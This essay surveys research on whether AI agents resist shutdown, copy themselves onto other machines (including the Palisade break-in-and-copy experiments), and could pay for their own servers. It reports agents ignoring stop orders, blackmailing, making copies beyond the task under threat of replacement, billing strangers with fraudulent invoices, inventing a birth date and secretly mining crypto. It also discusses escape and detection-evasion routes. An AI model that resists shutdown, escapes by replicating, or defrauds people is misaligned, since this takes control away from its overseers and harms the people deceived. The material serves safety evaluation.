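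They also told agents to fetch treasure from the north. On a safe route, GPT-4o complied every time and GPT-4o-mini only half the time. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each complied in a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, but they got only about half as far north as on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. If so, turning back did not reduce an agent's chance of getting the treasure, and this experiment cannot show whether agents turned back because they wanted to live or because they sensibly judged the task hopeless.

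### Extra copies under pressure

An agent could also try to stay in service by running more copies of itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would do this without being told to. They ran 21 models ten times on each of two jobs. In the first, the agent had to keep its service responding quickly as requests piled up. In the second, another program kept removing copies of the service to save resources, and the agent's instructions said its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available. They counted a run as overuse if the agent started more copies than the job needed.

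Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The rates differed sharply between the two jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 never overused copies in the first job but did so in 90% of runs in the second, while Qwen-2.5-72b's rate fell from 100% to zero.

Two variations on the first job come closer to testing self-preservation. In one, the agent was told that it was not permitted to use any of the system's resources. In the other, it was given the same ban and also told that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 90% of the ordinary runs, 20% under the ban and 30% under the ban with the threat. Zhang and colleagues see a worrying tendency to disregard limits when survival is at stake, but each condition had only ten runs, so the difference between 20% and 30% is a single run. Claude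 3.7 Sonnet made no copies in either variation. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every run of both, but never more than the job needed.

Human engineers also usually add copies to keep a busy service running. The second job asked the agent to keep a service available while something kept removing it, and the scoring counted a separate new copy of the service as success. Starting more copies than needed is a real fault because it can use up machines that other services rely on, but a clumsy administrator with no interest in survival could make the same mistake. For the commercial models, the weights stayed on the developers' servers, so the agent could copy only the program that called the model. Those copies were incomplete by the usual definition of self-replication, which includes the weights.

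A second publication, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports results for the second job from 21 models, 11 of which overused copies at least once. It comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as Zhang and colleagues' work, uses the same instructions and reports almost the same results, so it isn't an independent replication. None of the models in this test is newer than May 2025. The two publications disagree about Qwen3-32b. Zhang and colleagues give an overuse rate of 70% when the model reasons step by step first and 40% when it doesn't, while Liu and colleagues give the same figures the other way round. Both publications say that such reasoning makes agents more restrained, but only Liu and colleagues' figures for this model fit that claim.

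The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said it saw no spontaneous self-replication in its evaluations. This is compatible with the Shanghai finding if "spontaneous" means that nothing in the task calls for more copies, since both Shanghai tasks included something that did.

### Telling the explanations apart

The Quanta Magazine essay concludes that today's systems show no evidence of goals of their own, and that people have no reason to fear that AI will want to live unless they tell it to. When its author asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people give it, even if survival isn't one of them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the author that Hinton's argument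 rests on a false picture of intelligence, since a person who goes to fetch you a coffee doesn't first make sure that nobody can stop them.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, has a view that counts against Hinton's argument for a different reason. He thinks a system can care about existing only if it has something like a body that must keep maintaining itself or fall apart. In his view, survival would have to come before the tasks people set. He may be right about caring, but an agent that keeps working after a stop order is a problem for its operator whether or not it cares. Mitchell and Boudry both accept that even role-play could do serious harm.

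The experiments support a weak form of Hinton's claim. Agents sometimes carry on because they have unfinished work, as the cancelled jobs in ShutdownMod and DeepMind's control condition both suggest. His stronger claim, that sufficiently intelligent agents will all adopt survival as a goal, has less support because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ignored at most 0.3% of stop orders in each collection when they could check the source. Role-play probably explains part of the blackmail and the attacks in the game world, but it explains the ShutdownMod results poorly. In the developer sessions, a plain "Stop now, please" produced more failures (2.7%) than a more dramatic message about a human overseer ordering an emergency halt (0.4%).

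A better experiment would change only one circumstance of the shutdown at a time, because the explanations predict different results.

| Cause of the resistance | The job is already finished | The job can finish only if the agent stops | The prompt says that stopping comes first | The stop order is dramatic rather than routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on helps the task | Stops | Stops | May still resist | Little difference |
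| Unclear instructions | Stops | Stops | Stops | Little difference |
| Imitation of fiction | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Resists more |
| Survival as a goal in itself | Resists | Resists | May still resist | Little difference |

The second condition would be the most informative. If an agent's program takes up memory needed for the last step of its job, the agent should shut itself down if it cares only about the job, but stall or look for a workaround if it values staying on. In the other experiments, the same actions usually serve both goals, so the results can't show which one the agent is pursuing.

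Even if the task explanation is right, it is only partly reassuring. An operator can often remove the resistance easily by telling the agent in advance that stopping takes priority over the task. But the operator has to think of doing so, and even an agent with no lasting wish to survive will have the same reason to keep going in each new job. Nearly all of these experiments also supply the agent's goal in the prompt. A model could instead have acquired a goal during training that its developers don't know about, and cancelling the job would not remove that reason to resist. Biyani and colleagues propose running their test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have harmful goals.

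## Can an AI system copy itself?

A model's weights are a file that computers can easily copy, so people who say that AI cannot reproduce must mean more than copying the file. They may mean that an AI system can't make a working copy of itself unless a person sets up the new machine. Researchers have tested this claim since 2024, and it is no longer true under easy conditions. Or they may mean that a system isn't reproducing if it relies on computers it didn't build.

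### What reproducing requires

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), he answered that the machine needs a description of itself, which it must both follow to build its offspring and copy into the offspring. Without that copy, the offspring might work perfectly but could not reproduce. Living cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and duplicating it before they divide.

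An AI agent that can use a command line can copy its weights, the files a computer loads to run it, to another machine. For the copy to replicate too, the agent must also pass on its harness and the instruction to replicate. Without that instruction, the copy would answer questions as well as the original, but nothing would direct it to make another copy.

Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, considers the objection that a language model isn't self-sustaining because it depends on machines and code that it doesn't make. He replies that no known organism builds itself from scratch. Humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies can't produce, and viruses need a host cell for nearly all the machinery of reproduction.

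The ability to copy itself is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot reproduce, but it doesn't make AI any less dependent on humans. A virus can reproduce only inside a cell, and every copy of an AI system would similarly need to run on somebody's machine.

### Which copies can evolve

An agent that copies its weights produces an exact duplicate with no more work than copying a file. Hintze points out that exact copies cannot evolve, because natural selection requires inherited differences. He therefore built language models that reproduce less exactly and described the results in a manuscript submitted to the journal *Artificial Life*.

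In his main experiment, the description is a program about 1,800 characters long, which he calls a genome. When prompted, a small language model writes out the genome, and the computer runs it. The program creates a new model with random weights and trains it on the genome's text until it can reproduce the text. The cycle then repeats with the new model. Because a language model picks each character partly at random, it sometimes makes a mistake, which later models can inherit.

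Most copying mistakes broke the program, but selection could still improve it. Hintze started a population of 100 models from a genome that copied itself badly. Every model had the same computing budget, so those that needed less computation to train and copied themselves more accurately left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring had risen from 5.5% to 92%. In another experiment, the genome carried a table of moves for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Hintze selected for high scores, and the table became perfect after 107 steps, which took about 75 minutes on one graphics chip.

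These models are tiny, with at most about 1.2 million weights, and can do little except reproduce. Hintze also asked nine flagship models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, to write a genome of this kind. Five wrote one whose offspring had working offspring of their own. Two failed, one was unavailable, and a content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although it had already written Hintze's own genomes as his coding assistant. The five that succeeded wrote programs that breed much smaller models, as a human programmer could, but none of the flagship models reproduced itself.

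A large model that reproduced by this route would have to teach its child everything it had learned. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ready-made language models. The child started with random weights and trained on 2 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) generated by its parent, which took about two days on a data-centre chip. It learned to recite the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze expects every further generation to lose more. Training 100 children on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card, so he considers evolving a population of good copies infeasible for now.

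He also tried copying the weights with small random changes. Most of the changes that had any effect damaged the copying program, and many populations died out. In twelve populations, the models evolved a fault in the line of code that made the changes, so they went back to copying themselves exactly. These models did better than their rivals because none of their offspring carried a fatal change.

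These results weaken Boudry and Friederich's worry that AI systems could "go feral", because if a model escaped by copying its weights, the copies would be identical. But Hintze's argument covers only the weights. An agent can also edit its harness, its notes and the instructions it gives its copies, and the next generation would inherit those changes without any training. A model might also further train a copy of its weights on text it had inherited and altered. Hintze describes this route but did not test it.

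A copy can cause trouble without evolving. Of the methods Hintze considers, only exact copying passes on everything a large model can do, and it also takes the fewest resources.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested whether agents could copy themselves in this way. They tested 32 models, having already claimed success for two in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They counted a copy only if it ran separately from the original, could do everything the original could, and would keep running if the original stopped.

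The researchers told each agent to replicate itself in a new virtual machine and gave it the login details. The agent had to log in, transfer its weights and harness, install the software needed to run them, start an inference server and start the harness. The researchers had left some necessary packages off the agent's list, so it also had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Each model had ten trials, with a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on its size.

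Eleven of the 32 models replicated themselves at least once. The best two, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large, succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because an agent built on a commercial model can copy only its harness. If OpenAI shut down the server behind such an agent, the agent and its copy would both stop. To copy itself in full, a commercial model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems.

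The experiment also made replication easier because the agents didn't have to find, rent or break into a machine. Both virtual machines ran on one physical server, so cutting its power would have stopped the parent and the copy together. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as copying onto other machines or clusters, which is closer to what an operator would worry about.

Before this study, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on replication tasks and found that they could complete only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues say that those tests failed to bring out what the models could do. Their own harness made the model plan three steps ahead at every turn, and with it, models that ranked well below OpenAI's and Google's on public scoreboards made complete copies of themselves. A low score on a replication test may therefore reflect the harness as much as the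 model.

### Getting hold of a machine

A rogue agent would not be given login details. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, covers more of what such an agent would have to do: obtain computing power and money, obtain model weights, set up a copy on a machine, and keep that copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

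In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measure was generous, because the model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

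AISI has also followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models tested by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. Its tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and the models did worst at the later stages, which are setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine.

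RepliBench also scores each skill separately, whereas an escaped agent would need to use them in sequence, undetected. If a model succeeded at each of four independent steps 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to unprompted.

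*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence for autonomous replication its lowest grade, "speculative", because the study by Pan and colleagues supports it and the RepliBench paper counts against it. The two studies conflict less than the grade implies. Pan and colleagues supplied the machine and tested all the later steps together, while RepliBench tested more of the steps, but separately. The review's search for studies also ended in August 2025, so it omits the first experiment to combine breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it.

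### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, published that experiment in May 2026. They told each agent to take control of a second computer, which ran a deliberately insecure web application, and install a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find the weakness itself and decide how to move the weights. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The team did more than 1,000 runs across the whole project.

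The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues' headline rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task. The last column of the table counts those runs as failures.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Moved the weights there | The copy answered | The copy answered, refusals included |
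|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% |

GPT-5 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, released seven months later, produced one in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse, which was 15% of all its runs.

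All three Claude models broke into the target nearly every time, so the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started the server but couldn't get the copy to answer. Opus 4.6 usually completed every step. Easy targets can explain the successful break-ins but not this improvement, which came in setting up the copy, a stage that AISI had found difficult for the models of 2025.

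Air and colleagues also stress that the small Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4. The comparison is loose, because the Qwen model had a smaller file to move and passed the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session.

A copy that answers requests may still be unable to copy itself. To test this, the researchers saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set them to attack a new target. The success rate was 19% for the original, 9% for its copies and 6% for the copies of those copies, again excluding refusals.

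In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each agent passed on the original prompt along with the weights and harness, as von Neumann's scheme requires. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. If each copy attempt had the 33% chance of success that this model had against the first target, a chain of three copies would succeed about once in 27 tries.

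Copies could spread even at low success rates, because an agent that fails can try again. The number of copies grows whenever each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, this takes just over three attempts per copy, and at 6% it takes about 17. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take no longer, copies that survived for a day could spread even at the 6% rate, provided each could find about 17 machines as vulnerable as the ones in the test.

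Refusals would slow this down. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 78% of the third-generation runs. Counting those refusals, it made a new copy in 1.4% of attempts, or about one in 70. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

### How far the tests are from the open internet

The target computers in the Palisade experiment were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each ran one application with a single, simple flaw, and had neither an application firewall nor software to detect intruders. The application also held login details for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, said the researchers were testing in environments "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected the results to look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate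 monitoring.

The prompt also named the target, so no agent had to search the internet for one. A suitable target needs both an exploitable weakness and the right chips. Even the smaller Qwen models ran on a data-centre graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and few publicly reachable servers have hardware like that. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this at scale.

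O'Reilly, whom Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes from The Guardian, also thinks the size of the models would make copying very conspicuous, because each new machine would require sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network. Hintze likewise expects that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. This is reasonable, because most machines with suitable chips are in those places. In some runs, the agent also avoided the transfer between machines by downloading the same weights from Hugging Face, without any suggestion from the researchers. The download is just as large, but it comes from a public website that AI engineers use every day.

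The models with the highest success rates in the experiment did not copy themselves. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it produced a running copy of Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model. The 81% success rate therefore applies only to the first copy, and every later one would depend on what Qwen can do. If Anthropic then shut off access to Opus 4.6, that would stop the agent that started the chain but not the Qwen copies, so whether a developer could end such an outbreak depends on which model is in the copies as well as which model made them.

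Researchers also told the agents to replicate in all of these tests, so the results don't show whether models would try it unasked.

### Smaller machines

AI agents that copy themselves could run in far more places if they didn't need data-centre chips. Anthropic published a study of this possibility in October 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic said that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

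*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes two of the experiments. In one, Anthropic's researchers networked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-word page would take nearly half an hour, and an agent often has to produce many pages to finish a job.

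In the other experiment, GLM-5.2 tried to spread across eight simulated Android devices and reached all eight in four out of five trials. The researchers had left a maintenance connection on the devices open, with no password, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The first experiment used real boxes, but nothing spread between them. Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

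The study weakens the argument that replication must stay rare because suitable chips are rare. A group of cheap devices can hold a fairly large model, although the model currently runs too slowly to do much. Better small models would help replication more than faster devices would, since a smaller model needs fewer devices and less computing per word.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

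The largest AI companies publish frameworks listing the model abilities that would require them to add safeguards or delay a release. Replication used to be prominent in these frameworks. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, and that Google DeepMind tested for what it called self-proliferation.

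Anthropic and OpenAI have since given autonomous replication less weight, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first treated it as a trigger for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In the second version of its framework, in 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so replication no longer delays a release. Over roughly the same period, the success rates Palisade measured rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

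Developers could defend the change by arguing that a copy does harm only through what it goes on to do, such as attacking other computers, and that a company can test for those abilities directly. But such tests don't show whether the company could withdraw the model after discovering a problem. Turning off the developer's servers stops a model that can attack computers but can't replicate, whereas one that can do both may already be running somewhere else.

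## Could a copy pay for its own servers?

A copy on a hijacked machine runs without paying until the owner notices. If it rents a machine, its income from work, fraud or trading has to cover the cost of its computing, or somebody else has to make up the difference.

### The rent

If a pair of H100s, a common data-centre chip, rents for $5 to $8 an hour, running the pair for a year (8,760 hours) costs about $44,000 to $70,000. The pair has 160 gigabytes of memory, just enough for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. A single A100, an older chip, might rent for $1 to $2 an hour. The version with 80 gigabytes can run a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's experiment.

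The cost of running a frontier model is much less certain, because developers rarely publish the size of their best models. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 13 H100s just to hold the weights. In practice it would need 16, since these chips usually come eight to a machine.

| Hardware | Model it can hold | Rent per hour | Rent per day | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
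| One A100 (80 GB) | About 30 billion weights | $1–2 | $24–48 | $8,800–17,500 |
| Two H100s | About 70 billion weights | $5–8 | $120–192 | $44,000–70,000 |
| Sixteen H100s | About 1 trillion weights | $40–64 | $960–1,536 | $350,000–561,000 |

If each weight were stored in half a byte, the largest of these models would fit on one eight-chip machine, which would halve the bill. A model three times the size would roughly triple the bill.

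To spend less, an agent could keep its harness on a cheap ordinary server and rent two H100s for only one hour a day, which would cost $1,800 to $2,900 a year. It could also buy a model's output from a hosted service, which spreads the cost of each server over many customers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a claim by the Chinese company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour. But a company that sells access to its model can cut the agent off.

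### From one copy to thousands

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered whether escaped models could earn enough to support a large population of copies. In its scenario, someone steals or publishes a model's weights, or the model copies them out itself. The copies then earn money, spend it on more computing, and spread across enough hidden sites that the authorities cannot shut them all down. They could then do large-scale harm.

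METR found no decisive barrier to a population of rogue agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It estimated that they could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they competed successfully in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or a boss to trick a company into sending them money. At the rents above, $100 million would pay for 1,400 to 2,300 pairs of H100s for a year.

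METR nonetheless gave this threat lower priority than others. A plan with no impossible step can still be unlikely to work if several of its steps are difficult.

Sceptics tend to doubt that the copies could turn money into computing power. Police have never stopped email fraud, but copies that made $100 million from it would still have to spend the money on chips, and the companies that rent out chips can ask who is paying. The operation also becomes easier to notice as it grows. A customer renting two H100s looks like any small software company, but renting 4,000 would require either one very large customer or many small ones behaving alike.

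The reply is that such policing would have to cover everyone who rents an eight-chip machine, and most of them are legitimate businesses. Both sides could be right, because checks on buyers might keep the number of rogue copies small without stopping the first few.

### Agents designed to support themselves

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can plan and act online, and can get and spend the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human involvement. They argue that such agents could appear soon, and describe three mechanisms that would make them possible: the agent would earn enough to cover its costs, spend some of its money on setting up copies on other machines, and revise its own strategies and code as conditions changed.

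They expect agents to get there in stages. Today's agents rely on a sponsor for accounts and computing. An agent reaches the next stage when it controls its own money and breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. Its costs are running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. An agent that covers these costs still stops when its host shuts it down, so at the third stage it spreads copies over several hosts. At the fourth stage, it also adapts when platforms change their rules.

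An agent that spends more than it earns can't fix that just by copying itself. If it loses $10 a day, it and a copy will lose $20 between them unless the copy finds better-paid work. Copies that sell the same service may also compete for the same customers.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown an agent supporting itself for long under realistic conditions. Agents often fail at long freelance projects, and small early mistakes build up over many steps. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may get worse at things it used to do well. Few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it costs to run, so a system can look productive while losing money.

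Some argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. This is a good point, because a model that stops for lack of money can start again once there is money to run it. But something has to store the model's file and restart it, and if a person does this, the agent still depends on that person.

The agent also needs a way to pay. Banks ask customers to prove who they are, so Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to use cryptocurrency, which anyone with the right secret key can spend. Some sellers of model access and cloud computing already accept it. The developer may keep a share of the income, or may control a wallet that all the copies use. A developer who controls that wallet could stop the copies from paying their bills by taking the money out.

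Automaton, an open-source project released in February 2026, is an attempt to build an agent that pays for its own servers. Its creator, who goes by Sigil, describes it as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator, and says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Christopher (2026) explains how it works in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*. The agent wakes at set intervals to check its tasks and balance. It spends less when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and model output from Conway Cloud, a marketplace that accepts a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar and requires no account or identity check.

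A person wrote the goal of staying on into Automaton's design, so the agent has a reason to keep running without an evolved instinct or an unfinished task. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that letting such agents run without meaningful oversight was the wrong direction. Christopher was more sympathetic to the experiment, but said Conway Cloud had yet to show it could work at any meaningful scale. Sigil reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud, so an agent that pays its own bill there still depends on humans to host it.

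The first-hand accounts from agents like these are discouraging, though nobody has checked them. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis describes an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, or about ten days, but a deposit could have paid for that time instead of earnings. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent behind samiopenlife gives its costs as $30 a day. In another post, it gives them as $15 a day, or $870 over 58 days. In both posts it reports earning $50 from a single job, so its income covered between 2% and 6% of its costs. One publishing site banned the agent and another suspended it.

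On the platform build or die, users put down a deposit and an agent tries to earn more before the money runs out. The platform's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped, most because the money ran out and some because a user ended them. The list doesn't give the number still running, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. *Network Post-Mortem*, by an agent called thoth, describes a network of self-directed agents, most of which had gone quiet by the end of February 2026. It explains that each one depended on an operator to pay for its computing.

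### Running a business

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI on real businesses, has produced better evidence. At the end of November 2026, it gave three leading models five companies each and $1,000 per company, then left them for 77 hours to find their own ideas and customers. All 15 companies lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
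|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that these losses leave out the cost of running the models. If Fable needed 16 H100s, renting them for 77 hours would have cost $3,080 to $4,928, at least four times its five companies' combined revenue. Even a copy small enough to run on a single A100 would have added $77 to $154 to its losses.

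GPT-6.2 Astra came first after doing very little, because it concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable plan. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, relays Andon Labs' view that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Three days is also a short time to build a business. Fable turned 1.7% of its ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, which is a poor result but not a hopeless one.

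A rogue copy would find some things harder than these companies did and others easier. It would have to get its own US bank account, debit card and way to take card payments, all of which Andon Labs supplied to each company. But it could ignore Andon Labs' rules, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Some of the models were also limited by their own refusals to act dishonestly. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, whereas Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice.

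Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with fewer rules, in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Computing cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, and other purchases cost $360.

One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, hit the limits on its email accounts and started sending invoices instead, because the payment company Stripe would deliver them. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. The money would have rented two H100s for two to three months if everyone had paid, or for six to ten days if a tenth of it had come in. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices as soon as it saw complaints, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. Such complaints may also end a crude fraud before it raises enough to pay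 a yearly bill.

Agents running physical shops have done no better. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that an agent running a San Francisco shop had lost $62,000 after four months. In Stockholm, an agent running a café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in its first weeks, according to Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. An online agent would not need a shop lease or baristas, so these losses are weak evidence about whether it could afford a server. The agents' mistakes are more relevant. The café's agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and its operators think it lost track of what it had already bought.

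Agents also lose money in simulations, where tests can run for much longer. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran an imaginary software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with, and none did so reliably. A program that followed fixed rules and used no language model beat every model.

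### Working for clients

A copy might do better as a freelancer, since clients would supply the ideas and it would need no stock or advertising. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months.

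The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. If Fable 5, the best agent, attempted them all and got paid for 16.1%, it would earn about $97 per attempt. Its spending limit was $150 per project, and the limit for other models was $50, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.3% of the time, so it would earn about $50 per attempt, the same as its spending limit.

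| Model | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

These sums are rough, because the agents may have spent less than the limit and the projects they completed may have been worth less than average. The agents were also given the work, whereas a real freelancer has to win it but can choose which jobs to take. At the same average price, an agent that took only jobs it had a 50% chance of finishing would make $300 per attempt, twice Fable 5's spending limit. This supports Qu and colleagues' argument that an agent could be profitable in a narrow field long before it could do most jobs, provided it can tell in advance which jobs it will finish.

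An AI system that can do most of a job may still not get paid for it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that the research organisation Epoch AI does regularly, and the leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

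### Which bills a copy could meet

A copy might just be able to pay for the cheapest setup. Renting two H100s for an hour a day costs $150 to $240 a month. The February 2026 survey *agent economy report*, by another agent, mycel, found signs of revenue at only two of at least 27 agents, and estimated the more successful one's revenue at $50 to $200 a month. This is weak evidence, but the amounts are small enough to be believable.

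Keeping one A100 GPU running all month costs $730 to $1,460. Qu and colleagues mention an agent whose owner said it made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At that rate, it would have made about $870 a month, enough for an A100 at the lower price with about $140 left for everything else. No controlled test has yet shown an agent making this much after its other costs.

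Renting two H100s around the clock costs $3,650 to $5,840 a month, and none of the agents in these tests came close to earning that honestly. An agent that made 10% a year from trading would need about $440,000 in capital to pay even the lower rent. A successful fraud could cover it, and a single large payment from a deceived company might cover a year. Renting 16 H100s would cost $29,000 to $47,000 a month, which would take either a series of such frauds or a legitimate business far more profitable than any these models have run.

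Identity checks and account bans could hinder even a copy that has money. The agent in charge of the Stockholm café could not get a BankID, the digital identity that many Swedish companies ask for, so it signed a three-year electricity contract with a supplier that didn't require one instead of looking for the cheapest, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026). LinkedIn banned the accounts of AI agents that were running a start-up, according to Rock-Torcivia's *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (2026). A copy could get round such checks by lying, using services without them, or paying a person to sign up for it.

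A copy could also avoid paying rent by using someone else's computers. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining while a research team linked to Alibaba was training it. A copy running on hijacked computers would need no income, but it would have to stay hidden from their owner.

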